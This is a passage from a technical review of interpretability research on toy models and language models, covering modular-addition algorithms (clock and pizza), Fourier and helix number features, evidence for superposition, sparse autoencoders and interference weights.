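Finally, the output weights compare this position with the position of every possible answer c. Each circle adds a multiple of the following term to the logit of c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

This term reaches its maximum of 1 when a + b − c is a multiple of P, which means c is the correct answer.

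For example, 5 + 4 is 9, which leaves a remainder of 2 modulo 7. On the circle with k = 1, each step is 360/7, or about 51.4 degrees, so 5 is at 257.1 degrees and 4 is at 205.7 degrees. These angles add up to 462.9 degrees, which is the same position as 102.9 degrees, where 2 is. The scores for all seven answers are as follows.

| Answer c | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
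| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

One circle is enough to find the answer, but a second increases its lead over the next-best answer from 0.38 to 1.60. Additional circles matter more for larger moduli. With a single circle and P = 113, the correct answer scores 1 and some wrong answer always scores 0.998. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed used five circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the correct answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

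### The evidence from ablations

A sum of these cosine terms for the five frequencies explained 95 per cent of the variance in the network's logits. Nanda and colleagues also found that 433 of the 512 neurons closely followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. They replaced or removed parts of the network to check whether it depended on this structure.

| Change to the network | Loss |
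|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the parts of those formulas that depend on a + b | 0.00000006 |
| Remove every wave from the logits except those of the five frequencies | 0.00000007 |
| Remove the ten directions that carry the sines and cosines to the output | 5.27 |

Without those ten directions, the network did worse than random guessing, which would give a loss of about 4.73. Removing most of the other structure improved the network's performance, which suggests that the algorithm accounts for nearly everything useful the network does.

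Knowing the final algorithm also let Nanda and colleagues see it form during training. They measured the loss on the training pairs after removing the five frequencies from the logits. This loss rose between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, while the network's ordinary training and test losses hardly changed. The network was therefore replacing memorised answers with the circular algorithm well before its test accuracy jumped. Barez and colleagues regard grokking as the setting where researchers have demonstrated such progress measures most completely. But the method requires someone to understand the finished network first, and Nanda and colleagues note that their measures apply only to small networks on this one task.

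### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, showed that a small change in architecture can lead a network to learn a different algorithm. They trained two kinds of one-layer transformer on addition modulo 59. A network with ordinary attention learned the method described above, which they named the clock. A network whose attention weights were all fixed at the same value also placed the numbers on circles but combined them differently, using a method they called the pizza.

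The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the points for a and b. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle, so the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on. The logit for answer c is then approximately

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c)).

The clock lacks the first factor, which makes the pizza less reliable when a and b are nearly opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is then close to the centre, where all the lines meet. For example, 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 both equal 2 modulo 7. With k = 1, the clock gives the correct answer a score of 1 in both cases, while the pizza gives it 0.90 for 5 + 4 and 0.22 for 6 + 3.

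The two algorithms also need different operations. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) explains that the clock has to multiply parts of the two embeddings together, whereas the pizza starts by adding them. The pizza's remaining step needs absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily. This may be why a network without normal attention tends to learn the pizza.

When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the network with fixed attention, the pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in the logits and the clock formula about 75 per cent. The clock formula fits fairly well even though it is wrong for this network, so a good fit is weak evidence for an algorithm unless researchers also test other candidate algorithms.

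They then blended fixed and ordinary attention in different proportions. Networks switched sharply from the pizza to the clock as the share of ordinary attention increased, and wider networks needed a larger share to switch. Some networks seemed to use both algorithms at once, on different circles.

Many networks used neither algorithm. By a strict criterion, only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers had circular embeddings, and only 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers did. The others arranged the numbers in lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out how those networks add. Their sample included many networks with partly fixed attention, so these percentages do not apply to standard transformers. Nanda and colleagues had found broadly similar results across networks with different numbers of layers, which suggests that the details of training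 also matter.

A more abstract description may cover both algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that clock and pizza networks both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem implies, for example, that a number from 0 to 9 can be identified from its remainders after division by 2 and by 5. Since 59 is prime, it cannot be split up in this way, but a neuron with k = 15 responds to roughly every fourth number, because 59/15 is about 3.9. Several groups of such neurons, each with a different spacing, can together identify one answer. This description leaves out how each kind of network combines a and b.

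### Two accounts of the same permutation networks

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) extended the work to other operations to test whether different networks converge on the same solutions, an idea called universality.

The main task Chughtai and colleagues studied was to combine two permutations, or rearrangements, of five objects into the single permutation that has the same effect. The 120 possible permutations form a group, as do the numbers under addition modulo 113. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network assigns each permutation a matrix, multiplies the matrices for its two inputs, and compares the product with the matrix for each possible answer. Such an assignment of matrices is called a representation of the group. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, and the method reduces to the one that Nanda and colleagues found.

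In Chughtai and colleagues' main network, two representations explained 84.8 per cent of the variance in the logits. Removing the more important product from the neurons raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55. They believed that all the networks they examined, across seven groups and two architectures, used this general method. But networks with different random starting weights learned different representations, in different numbers and orders. They concluded that the evidence favours weak universality, in which networks share general principles, but counts against strong universality, in which they share specific features and circuits.

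Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment with the same architecture and reached a different conclusion about the algorithm. In their account, the network's neurons check whether the answer belongs to certain sets of permutations, called cosets, and the network does not multiply matrices. One such coset contains all the permutations that move the first object to the fifth place. Twenty-five checks of this kind, one for each pairing of object and place, identify any permutation of five objects.

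The simplest case is whether a permutation is even or odd, meaning whether it takes an even or an odd number of swaps to produce. Suppose a neuron adds 1 for an even first input and −1 for an odd one, and does the reverse for the second input. If both inputs are even or both are odd, the sum is 0 and the combined permutation is even. If the first is even and the second is odd, the sum is 2, so the neuron fires, and the combined permutation is odd. If the first is odd and the second is even, the combined permutation is also odd, but the sum is −2, which the ReLU turns into 0. The neuron therefore fires for only half of the odd combined permutations, and the network needs other neurons to detect the rest.

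This account predicts that replacing the ReLU with an absolute value should help, because −2 would then become 2 and the neuron would detect every odd answer. When Stander and colleagues made this replacement in 128 trained networks, average accuracy was 100 per cent and the loss fell. Reversing the sign of both inputs' contributions had no effect, but reversing only one reduced accuracy to zero, as the account implies. In 126 of the networks, removing the neurons that did not respond to cosets left accuracy unchanged.

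Stander and colleagues found no evidence of matrix multiplication except in the trivial case of even and odd, where the matrices are single numbers. They argue that most of the earlier evidence fits cosets equally well. For example, the logits would match the matrix calculation because the network counts how many cosets two permutations share. The earlier ablations don't distinguish the two accounts, because both imply that the same weights matter. The coset account seems stronger for these networks, since it also predicts the effect of the absolute value. But it can't simply replace the circular account of addition modulo 113, because a group with a prime number of members has no smaller groups inside it from which to form useful cosets.

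Small networks trained on the same data can learn different algorithms, so analysing one network does not establish what other small networks learn, let alone language models. To generalise, researchers need to train many networks, vary the architecture, and report how often each algorithm appears. Even then, they may disagree about what a network does, as careful researchers did after completely analysing the same small permutation networks.

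Some of the variation may be specific to modular addition. When the modulus is prime, multiplying every number by the same nonzero constant preserves all the sums but changes one frequency into another, so addition modulo 113 does not favour k = 14 over k = 15. Decimal numbers in ordinary text lack this symmetry, so language models might learn more similar frequencies to one another than small networks do.

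### Ordinary addition in language models

Language models mostly need ordinary addition, which differs from modular addition. In ordinary addition, 5 + 4 is 9, whereas modulo 7 it is 2. The size of the sum matters, and adding long numbers involves carrying. But ordinary addition includes modular addition, since the last digit of a + b is the sum modulo 10.

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, studied GPT-2-XL, a model with 48 layers and about 1.5 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on word problems that add two numbers up to 260, and it then answered 99.74 per cent of new problems correctly. They used Fourier analysis to break down each layer's contribution to the logits into waves across the possible answers. The strongest short waves repeated about every 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 numbers.

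For the problem 15 + 93, a wave that repeats every 10 numbers can peak equally at 98, 108 and 118, which fixes the last digit. A long wave peaks around 108 but is almost as high at neighbouring numbers, and together the two waves identify 108 as the answer. Zhou and colleagues tested this explanation by removing long waves (low frequencies) or short waves (high frequencies) from the outputs of the attention layers, the MLPs or both.

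| Layers changed | Accuracy without low frequencies | Accuracy without high frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLPs | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

The MLPs thus mainly estimate the size of the answer, while the attention layers mainly determine the last digit. The errors are consistent with this. Without low frequencies in the MLPs, the model was often wrong by 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. Without high frequencies in the attention layers, it was wrong by less than 6.

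This is good causal evidence that GPT-2-XL uses periodic features, but the model had received extra training on the task. Zhou and colleagues found similar waves in two models without such training, GPT-J and Phi-2, after showing them four solved examples. They could examine only the answers of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, where the errors were mostly multiples of 10. That is weak evidence about the mechanism, because a model that added digit by digit and carried incorrectly would also be off by multiples of 10.

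When GPT-2-XL was trained from random weights on the addition problems alone, it reached 94.4 per cent accuracy but had none of the periodic features found in the pretrained model. This network is a toy model by Liu's definition, because its data are artificial. It learned a different mechanism from the pretrained model despite having the same architecture and task, whereas much smaller networks trained on modular addition had features like those of the pretrained model.

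The difference came from the number-token embeddings learned in pretraining. A smaller model, GPT-2-small, reached only 54 per cent accuracy when trained from scratch, but 100 per cent in all five runs when its number embeddings were copied from the pretrained version and held fixed.

*Convergent Evolution* (2026) suggests why training on addition alone may fail to produce periodic features. If a model splits long numbers into three-digit tokens, it has to compute each token of the answer modulo 1,000, so its task includes modular addition and it forms circular representations. If every number fits into one token, as in the experiment with GPT-2-XL, several strategies work, and the representation the model learns depends on the optimiser, the rule that updates the weights. Whether a toy model of addition resembles a language model may therefore depend on how it splits numbers into tokens,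 a detail that a researcher could easily leave out.

### Helices and the clock hypothesis

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) made the stronger claim, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, that three language models with 6 to 8 billion parameters use a form of the clock algorithm itself. The study tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and they solved 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 per cent respectively.

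They proposed that the models represent a number *a* with nine quantities: *a* itself, and a sine and cosine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. With only one period, the numbers would lie along a helix, each a little higher and further round than the last. The linear term, *a*, records the number's size, which a circle alone cannot do.

To test the proposal, Kantamneni and Tegmark used activation patching, in which researchers copy activations from one run of a model into another. They gave GPT-J a sum with a different first number, replaced the activations at that number's position with the helix for a, and measured how much the logit of the correct answer to a + b rose. At the best layer, the helix raised it by 7.21, about 86 per cent of the 8.34 rise from inserting the complete activations from the a + b run. Nine directions chosen by principal component analysis raised it by 6.13,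 and a polynomial in a by only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no causal effect, so the formula's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result.

The 86 per cent figure measures how well the helix carries one input, not how much of the model's arithmetic researchers understand. The patching tests used only problems that the model solved, which excludes the roughly one-fifth that GPT-J got wrong. The helix was a worse fit for some other operations. For multiplication by 1.5, it raised the logit by 5.16, compared with 6.65 for principal components and 7.86 for the original activations. Kantamneni and Tegmark concluded that the models may represent numbers in additional ways for such tasks.

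Their evidence for the clock is less decisive than their evidence for the helix. In GPT-J, they found that a few attention heads move the helices for a and b to the last token, MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b, and later layers turn that helix into an answer. At some layers, the nine quantities for a + b described the last token's activations better than 27 principal components did. They found the a + b helix in all three models and considered this compelling evidence of the clock, because computing that helix is the algorithm's central step.

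But the pizza algorithm also produces the sine and cosine of w(a + b), multiplied by a factor that depends on a − b. Finding a representation of the sum on a circle therefore does not by itself distinguish the pizza algorithm from the clock algorithm. A more direct test would check whether that representation weakens when a and b are on opposite sides of a circle. Zhong, Liu and colleagues used this test to separate the two algorithms in small networks.

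*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) instead proposes that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", simple rules carried out by individual neurons, and have no single procedure for it. One neuron in its analysis promotes answers between 4 and 6, most strongly the tokens "5", "005" and "05".

The two descriptions are partly compatible. A neuron that promotes even answers follows a simple rule, but it also contributes a wave with period 2. Similarly, a neuron that promotes a range of answers helps to estimate the sum's size. Many such neurons could produce the pattern that Zhou and colleagues measured. The dispute is then whether the rules form one organised calculation, as the clock hypothesis implies, or a loose collection that happens to cover most cases. One test would be to use the clock hypothesis to predict which sums a model gets wrong.

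### How much of the toy algorithm carried over

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) strengthens the case that periodic features matter in language models, but it also reveals a difference from the small networks. On tasks with cyclic concepts, for which counting wraps around, Llama appears to use ordinary base-10 addition rather than circles that match the length of the cycle, even though these tasks are much closer to modular addition than ordinary sums are. Features with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which the researchers had identified using only addition problems, were also present in the cyclic tasks, and altering them steered the model's answers. A circle with period 10 doesn't wrap around in the right place for a cycle of twelve, for example, so the model must make that adjustment in some other way.

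*Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) trained small models on modular addition and subtraction problems written in several artificial languages, and found that a few Fourier components were both sufficient and necessary for each language and task. This further supports the original circular account for networks trained on modular arithmetic but does not extend it to ordinary language models.

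The modular toy models also cannot explain longer sums, since those networks never have to carry. *Close enough?* (2026) cites work by Wen and colleagues in which a model's errors on sums of about ten digits tended to be off by one, because noise pushed an internal carry signal over the boundary between digits. The single-token experiments do not test this part of addition.

The form of representation has therefore carried over best from small networks to language models. Several pretrained models represent numbers with waves, and interventions show that these waves affect their answers. The waves in language models follow the decimal system, while those in the small networks depend on the modulus and vary between runs. Part of the computation has also carried over, since language models use periodic features to work out the last digit of a sum, which is addition modulo 10. The complete clock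 algorithm remains a hypothesis about how language models add.

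## Measurements of superposition in large language models

Superposition is a broader claim than the circular representation of numbers because it concerns how a network represents all of its features. The direct test would be to count a language model's features and compare the total with the model's number of dimensions. Nobody has a complete list of a model's features, so researchers have tested consequences of superposition that they can observe without one.

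### The four observations

Elhage and colleagues considered the best validation of their toy model to be its agreement with what researchers had already seen in the neurons of larger networks. They gave four examples:

1. Polysemantic neurons occur in a wide range of networks, and they also formed in the toy networks that computed absolute values.
2. Clean and polysemantic neurons often occur in the same layer, as they did in those toy networks.
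3. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, the share of polysemantic neurons increases with depth. Later layers detect higher-level things, such as floppy ears, which are probably rarer than the simple edges that early layers detect. The toy networks became more polysemantic as features became sparser.
4. Neurons in the first MLP layer of language models are often extremely polysemantic. If this layer works out which meaning a token has, such as whether "die" is English, German, Dutch or Afrikaans, its features should be very sparse.

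They also noticed that many toy neurons resembled neurons researchers had already found in language models, which look interpretable when strongly active but respond to other things at lower levels. These toy neurons had a large weight for one feature and smaller weights for a few others, so nearly all of their strongest activations would come from the feature with the large weight.

Researchers knew all of this before the toy model existed, and they proposed superposition to explain polysemantic neurons. Anyone who knows the facts in advance can adjust a model until it reproduces them. The agreement here comes from the absolute-value networks, the third design that Elhage and colleagues tried. A new prediction is a harder test, because nobody can adjust the model to fit an unknown result.

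Explaining the last two observations also requires guesses about sparsity. Polysemantic neurons are most common in the late layers of a vision model but very common in the first MLP layer of language models. The toy model is consistent with both patterns if features are especially sparse in those layers. Elhage and colleagues did not measure feature density in either kind of network and listed estimating it as an open question.

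Evidence favours superposition over a rival explanation only if it is less likely under the rival. One rival is rotation. Suppose a layer represents features a and b by perpendicular directions at 45 degrees to its two neurons. The neurons then hold (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, so each is polysemantic, responding to both features. Adding the two values and dividing by √2 recovers a exactly, with no interference from b. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) also distinguishes polysemantic neurons from overlapping features.

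Rotation is a less natural explanation for MLP neurons, because their nonlinearity makes features somewhat more likely to align with individual neurons. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) mentions another alternative explanation, that features come to share a neuron incidentally. Rotation or incidental sharing could produce the first two observations, but neither seems to predict by itself that polysemantic neurons become more common with depth. This third observation is therefore better evidence for superposition, provided that later features really are sparser.

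Closer study of neurons in language models has produced somewhat stronger evidence. Shi and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which Gurnee and colleagues tried to predict more than a hundred properties of text from the activations of only a few neurons in the Pythia models. In early layers, single neurons could distinguish a compound word from other word pairs that shared one of its tokens, but they also responded to unrelated phrases. For one compound, the sum of three neurons separated it almost perfectly from the other pairs. One would expect this if several neurons jointly stored many sparse features. But Gurnee and colleagues did not try to show that there were more features than neurons, and each neuron might instead have detected some finer property the phrases shared.

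Elhage and colleagues made one new prediction, that mixture-of-experts models should need less superposition. These models divide their neurons into blocks and run only some of the blocks for each token, so adding neurons takes little extra computation. Shi and colleagues found no direct test of the prediction. The closest experiment they cite split neurons into sparser ones without adding non-zero weights, which made the neurons less polysemantic and improved accuracy. But splitting them at random helped nearly as much, and the change affected the architecture as well as the amount of superposition.

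### A prediction about loss and width

A language model's loss falls roughly as a power of its size, a pattern called a neural scaling law. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) used a toy model to predict how superposition affects this scaling, and compared the prediction with four families of language models.

Their toy network is nearly the same as the original one, with n features and m dimensions, but its features differ in frequency instead of importance. Feature i is active with probability pᵢ, and when active, its value is drawn uniformly between 0 and 2. In the largest experiments, n was 10,240, m ranged from 8 to 1,024, and one feature was active on average.

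Liu and colleagues controlled the amount of superposition through weight decay, without changing the data. Ordinary weight decay shrank the vectors of rare features to zero, and the network kept only about as many features as it had dimensions, which they call weak superposition. When they reversed the decay, training pulled every feature's vector towards length one and the network represented all the features, which they call strong superposition.

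Under weak superposition, the loss comes from the features that the network leaves out. Each active feature contributes the average of its squared value, which is 4/3, so if the network keeps the m most frequent features, the loss is

L = (4/3) Σ_{i>m} pᵢ.

If the frequencies follow a power law, with pᵢ proportional to 1/i^α and α greater than 1, the loss is roughly proportional to 1/m^(α−1). How the loss changes with the width m therefore depends on the data.

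Under strong superposition, the loss comes from overlaps between directions. Among n directions of length one in m dimensions, the largest squared dot product is at least

(n − m)/(m(n − 1)),

which is close to 1/m when n is much larger than m. With 50,000 directions, it is 0.00098 in 1,000 dimensions and 0.00048 in 2,000. Doubling the width roughly halves the unavoidable overlap, so the loss should be proportional to 1/m, almost regardless of how common each feature is.

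The results from the trained toy networks matched this. The fitted exponents were 1.01 ± 0.05 for frequencies that fell exponentially with rank, 1.0 ± 0.1 for a power law and 0.89 ± 0.05 for a linear decline. The exponent rose only when the frequencies were very unequal, with α above about 1.5. Liu and colleagues found this exception by experiment and did not derive it.

They then examined the OPT, Qwen2.5, GPT-2 and Pythia families, whose models range from about 100 million to about 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and took its direction from the output matrix, which turns the final activations into logits. They measured each model's loss on four collections of text and fitted

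L = C/m^a + L₀.

The fit used the same C and a for all the models, with a separate L₀, the part of the loss that does not depend on size, for each combination of model family and text collection. The fitted exponent a was 0.91 ± 0.04. The exponent calculated from published results for the Chinchilla models was similar, at 0.88 ± 0.06.

These values are much closer to the prediction for strong superposition than for weak superposition. Token frequencies follow a power law with α close to 1, so with 50,000 tokens, going from 1,000 to 2,000 dimensions would reduce the loss by only about 18 per cent under weak superposition. Under strong superposition, the predicted reduction is 50 per cent. The fitted exponent implies a reduction of about 47 per cent in the part of the loss that depends on width.

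### What Liu and colleagues measured and what they assumed

The comparison is only as good as the link between the toy network's features and a language model's tokens.

| Quantity in the language models | Basis |
|---|---|
| Overlaps between token directions | Measured; roughly proportional to 1/m, but too noisy for Liu and colleagues to fit a line |
| Lengths of token directions | Measured; none were zero |
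| Loss on four text collections | Measured |
| Frequencies of tokens | Measured in samples of a million tokens |
| Exponent a | Fitted to the losses together with 17 other parameters |
| Which features the model represents | Assumed to be its tokens |
| Loss due to processing in the layers | Assumed to be similar in size to the loss due to overlaps |

Liu and colleagues concluded that the models were in strong superposition because every token had a non-zero vector and there were many more tokens than dimensions. Almost any language model would meet this condition, since its designers choose a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens and a width of at most a few thousand. Meeting it is weak evidence about whether the earlier layers represent more abstract features in the same way.

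Tokens are also an unusually easy case for superposition because only one token comes next at each position. Elhage and colleagues noted that a network can tolerate extreme superposition if it has to represent only one item at a time. Abstract features, such as a text's language, topic and tone, however, often occur together.

An average squared dot product of 1/m between a language model's feature directions does not show that training arranged them to limit interference, because directions chosen at random in m dimensions have the same average. Liu and colleagues also looked at how much the overlaps varied and found that frequent features were usually spaced more evenly than random directions, but they reported this comparison only for the toy networks.

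The fitted exponent is better evidence, because the theory predicts a specific number that the data could have contradicted. The paper gives no R² for the fit to the language models, although it reports that the losses lie close to a straight line against 1/m within each family and text collection. The 16 separate constants make the formula quite flexible. If ± 0.04 is a standard error, the exponent of 0.91 is a little more than two standard errors below 1, but the exponents for some of the toy networks fell short of 1 by a similar amount.

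A more important difficulty is that wider models also tend to be deeper and have more parameters. Liu and colleagues accept that some of the loss probably comes from processing in the layers. They argue that this loss should shrink at about the same rate as the loss from overlaps if designers balance depth and width well, but they don't know how the loss from processing depends on depth. Other theories also predict a loss proportional to 1/m, for instance because a wider network averages over more noisy parts. Liu and colleagues think those theories apply mainly to networks with more capacity than they need, which probably doesn't describe language models.

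A stronger test would change the amount of superposition in a language model while keeping its width fixed, as Liu and colleagues did in the toy networks. They suggest that encouraging superposition could let smaller models match larger ones, and they point to nGPT, an architecture that keeps its vectors at length one and trains faster than usual. But its faster training is another fact they knew in advance, and nGPT differs from an ordinary transformer in more than its amount of superposition.

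### What sparse autoencoders add

Sparse autoencoders seem to offer a more direct test, because researchers use them to look for features inside the network instead of assuming that features are tokens. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which studies Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, says that the toy models helped prompt this work by showing that superposition occurs in some networks. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* notes that Anthropic extracted millions of interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet and that OpenAI obtained similar results with GPT-4. Since the layers of language models typically have only thousands of dimensions, finding millions of features would seem to confirm superposition.

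The researcher chooses how many directions an autoencoder learns, so that number does not measure how many features the network has. According to Shi and colleagues, an autoencoder may also split one feature into several, merge one property into another, or return different directions when retrained. Traditional methods such as principal component analysis cannot reveal superposition, because they never return more directions than there are dimensions.

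The interpretability of the directions is still some evidence of superposition. Barez and colleagues report that many of the directions respond to a single property much more consistently than neurons do, and that altering some of them changes the model's behaviour. One would expect this if the model stored features in superposition, but perpendicular features that are rotated relative to the neurons could also look clearer once an autoencoder had found their directions. Barez and colleagues conclude that superposition in large language models "remains a hypothesis, not an established fact".

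Controls with random components can show how much of an autoencoder's success comes from the method. Researchers often judge a direction by how well a verbal description predicts when it is active, or by how altering it changes the model's output. Shi and colleagues cite work by Korznikov and colleagues on autoencoders whose directions could barely move from their random starting positions. These autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several such evaluations, so a high score does not show that an autoencoder has found the model's own features.

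In another control, researchers train an ordinary autoencoder on activations from a network with random weights. This network has learned nothing about text, but its activations still differ between words, so the autoencoder may find directions that correspond to words or topics. If the autoencoder scores as well on this network as on a trained one, its score is not evidence that training produced the features.

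A defender of autoencoders can reply that this would be a problem for the score, not for superposition. Random weights that squeeze many sparse properties of the input into fewer dimensions produce a kind of superposition, and an autoencoder that recovers those properties is working correctly. This is reasonable, but a defender who argues this way concedes that the autoencoder may be describing the input rather than anything the network has learned. Defenders can also rely on tests in which a trained network should behave differently from a random one, such as whether altering a direction changes its answers in the expected way.

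Mathematical results give another reason to insist on such tests. Shi and colleagues describe a proof that, in suitable random one-layer networks, a simple linear calculation on the activations is enough to tell whether any two input features are both active. The information is thus available in a network that has never learned to use it. For this reason, they place finding a feature in the activations near the bottom of their scale of evidence, and explaining how the network computes with it at the top.

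*Superposition as Lossy Compression* proposes a way to turn an autoencoder's output into a measurement of superposition. It calculates each learned direction's share of the total activity, pᵢ, and uses the shares to define an effective number of features:

F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

If four directions are equally active, F is 4. If one accounts for 97 per cent of the activity and the others for 1 per cent each, F is only about 1.2. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the effective number of features per neuron. This measure corrects for directions that are almost never used, but not for feature splitting. If the autoencoder split every feature into two equally active halves, F would double even though the network had not changed.

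Two studies of how superposition relates to adversarial examples measured different things, and neither had an independent count of features to check against. According to Shi and colleagues, one study found that image classifiers trained to resist such examples were easier for autoencoders to reconstruct, and took this as a sign of less superposition. In the other, however, which used the measure F, the number of features sometimes rose as networks became more resistant.

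### Features that are correlated or need more than one dimension

The simplest toy experiments assume that features are independent and that each has a single direction. Language models seem to depart from both assumptions. Shi and colleagues describe work by Engels and colleagues, who found that language models represent the days of the week and the months of the year as points on circles, each in a two-dimensional part of the activation space. When Engels and colleagues replaced the activations in these parts with those from other inputs, the models' answers changed on two sets of questions, which shows that the models actually use the circles.

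When a model represents the days of the week on a circle, it is harder to say how many features there are, because the same activations can be described in two ways. If each day is a separate feature, the model stores seven features in two dimensions, which is superposition. If the day of the week is one two-dimensional feature, the model stores it in exactly the number of dimensions it needs.

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* gives a reason for preferring the first description, at least for months. The researchers used the same kind of ReLU network as the original toy experiments but replaced the invented features with 10,000 common words. Each of about 1.6 million training examples recorded which of these words appeared in a short stretch of Wikipedia text. When a network compressed the words into 1,000 dimensions, the directions for the twelve months formed a circle. The months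 also formed a circle when the researchers applied principal component analysis to the original data, because neighbouring months tend to appear with similar words. A circle can therefore arise from twelve separate but correlated features.

Overlap between correlated features can help here too. Suppose two words always appear together, and a network gives both the same direction with length 1/√2. The output for the first word is then half its own value plus half the value of the second, which adds up to the correct value. In the Wikipedia data, "December" similarly helped the network reconstruct "Christmas".

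This arrangement also allows smaller weights, so weight decay favours it. Storing d features with directions of length one requires a total squared length of d, whereas projecting correlated features onto m shared dimensions requires only m. In the Wikipedia networks, related words formed clear clusters with 200 dimensions and weaker ones with 800, but weight decay restored the clear clusters. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, which used independent features, weight decay instead made the network drop features. The effect of weight decay on a language model probably depends on how strongly its features are correlated, so the simpler toy model may give the wrong prediction.

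These networks reconstruct lists of words rather than predict text, so they can't establish how the circles in language models arise. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) used a fairly small set of properties that people had rated, and reports evidence that language models align the directions of related properties instead of keeping them as nearly perpendicular as possible. This agrees with the results from the Wikipedia networks and counts against treating all overlap as unwanted noise.

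Some representations may not consist of straight directions. Shi and colleagues cite a report by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, who found that a language model represented a quantity in a counting task along a curve in a few dimensions. A sparse autoencoder breaks such a curve into separate directions, each active along one stretch of it. Someone looking at those directions might conclude that the model has many sparse features when it has one continuous quantity. The curve is therefore a clearer problem for the toy model than the circle of months, which may still consist of twelve ordinary features.

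Language models could still have superposition, storing many curves and circles in overlapping parts of the same space. But then a count of single directions would not measure how much the models store, and a formula derived for independent features would not give the interference between the curves and circles. Shi and colleagues note that Sharkey and colleagues have asked whether the assumptions behind sparse autoencoders are fundamentally valid or only useful in practice.

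### Interference in the weights

If features overlap in a network's activations, the connections between them should show signs of it too. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) of Anthropic examined this in an informal note, *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. They start from the effective connection between two features, calculated by multiplying the weights along the path from one to the other. When many features share a few dimensions, some of these connections serve no purpose and exist only because the features' directions overlap. They call these connections interference weights.

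The original toy network shows this clearly because its task is to copy each feature to the output. Ideally, each feature would have a connection of 1 to its own output and 0 to the others. If five features form a pentagon in two dimensions, each instead has connections of about 0.31 to the outputs of its two neighbours and −0.81 to those of the other two. Someone who read these numbers as a circuit might conclude that the network has learned to relate the five features, although they are independent.

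Olah and colleagues consider two main definitions of interference. One compares each connection with its ideal value in a larger network without superposition and counts the difference as interference. The other removes one connection at a time, measures how much the loss increases, and counts the connection as interference if removing it does little or no harm. The definitions can disagree, and applying either to a large model would take a great deal of computation. Ten million features have 100 trillion possible connections, and Olah and colleagues worry that a complete description might require billions of features.

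Olah and colleagues point to similarities with toy networks as evidence that language models have interference weights. An earlier Anthropic study, *Towards Monosemanticity*, used a sparse autoencoder to find features in a one-layer language model and calculated how each feature affected the logits. For a feature that responded to Hebrew text, the distribution of these effects looked much like the distribution of weights in a toy network with 100 features and 20 dimensions. When Olah and colleagues trained two toy networks from different random starts, the useful connections were clearly positive in both, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. An earlier comparison of two language models had produced a similar pattern.

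As with the four observations of 2022, the researchers already knew the patterns they wanted to reproduce. They stopped training the toy network early because this gave a closer match. The toy network also failed to reproduce one important pattern. In the language model, a feature that responded to base64, a way of encoding data as text, had useful and useless connections that overlapped in size, so ignoring the small ones could not separate them. Olah and colleagues obtained a similar overlap in a more complicated toy network with 128 features and 16 dimensions, but they could not find settings that preserved all the patterns they wanted when they trained it to completion.

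Olah and colleagues also tested ways to identify useful connections that require less computation, such as choosing the largest ones or those with the largest average effect on the output. In the toy networks, they could check these choices by measuring how much removing each connection changed the loss. They proposed making the same check for a small number of connections in a large model, but did not do so in the note. They also did not test whether one can safely ignore interference weights when looking for harmful behaviour in a language model. They thought this was likely but were not fully convinced, partly because interference weights affect what the model computes and may contribute to adversarial examples.

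## Interpretability methods tested on networks with a known answer

Researchers can also test an interpretability method by applying it to a toy model whose features or algorithm they already know and comparing the result with the correct answer. The toy model only has to resemble a language model in the respects that affect whether the method succeeds.

### What failing and passing establish

If a method fails such a test, the argument against it runs as follows:

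1. If the method works on language models, it also works on this toy model.
2. It does not work on this toy model.
3. Therefore, it does not work on language models.

The first premise is plausible when the toy model is easier than a language model in every way that matters to the method. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso rely on this premise when they call their synthetic data a "lower-bound test". They argue that an autoencoder is unlikely to work on a language model if it fails on this data, where features are linear directions by design.

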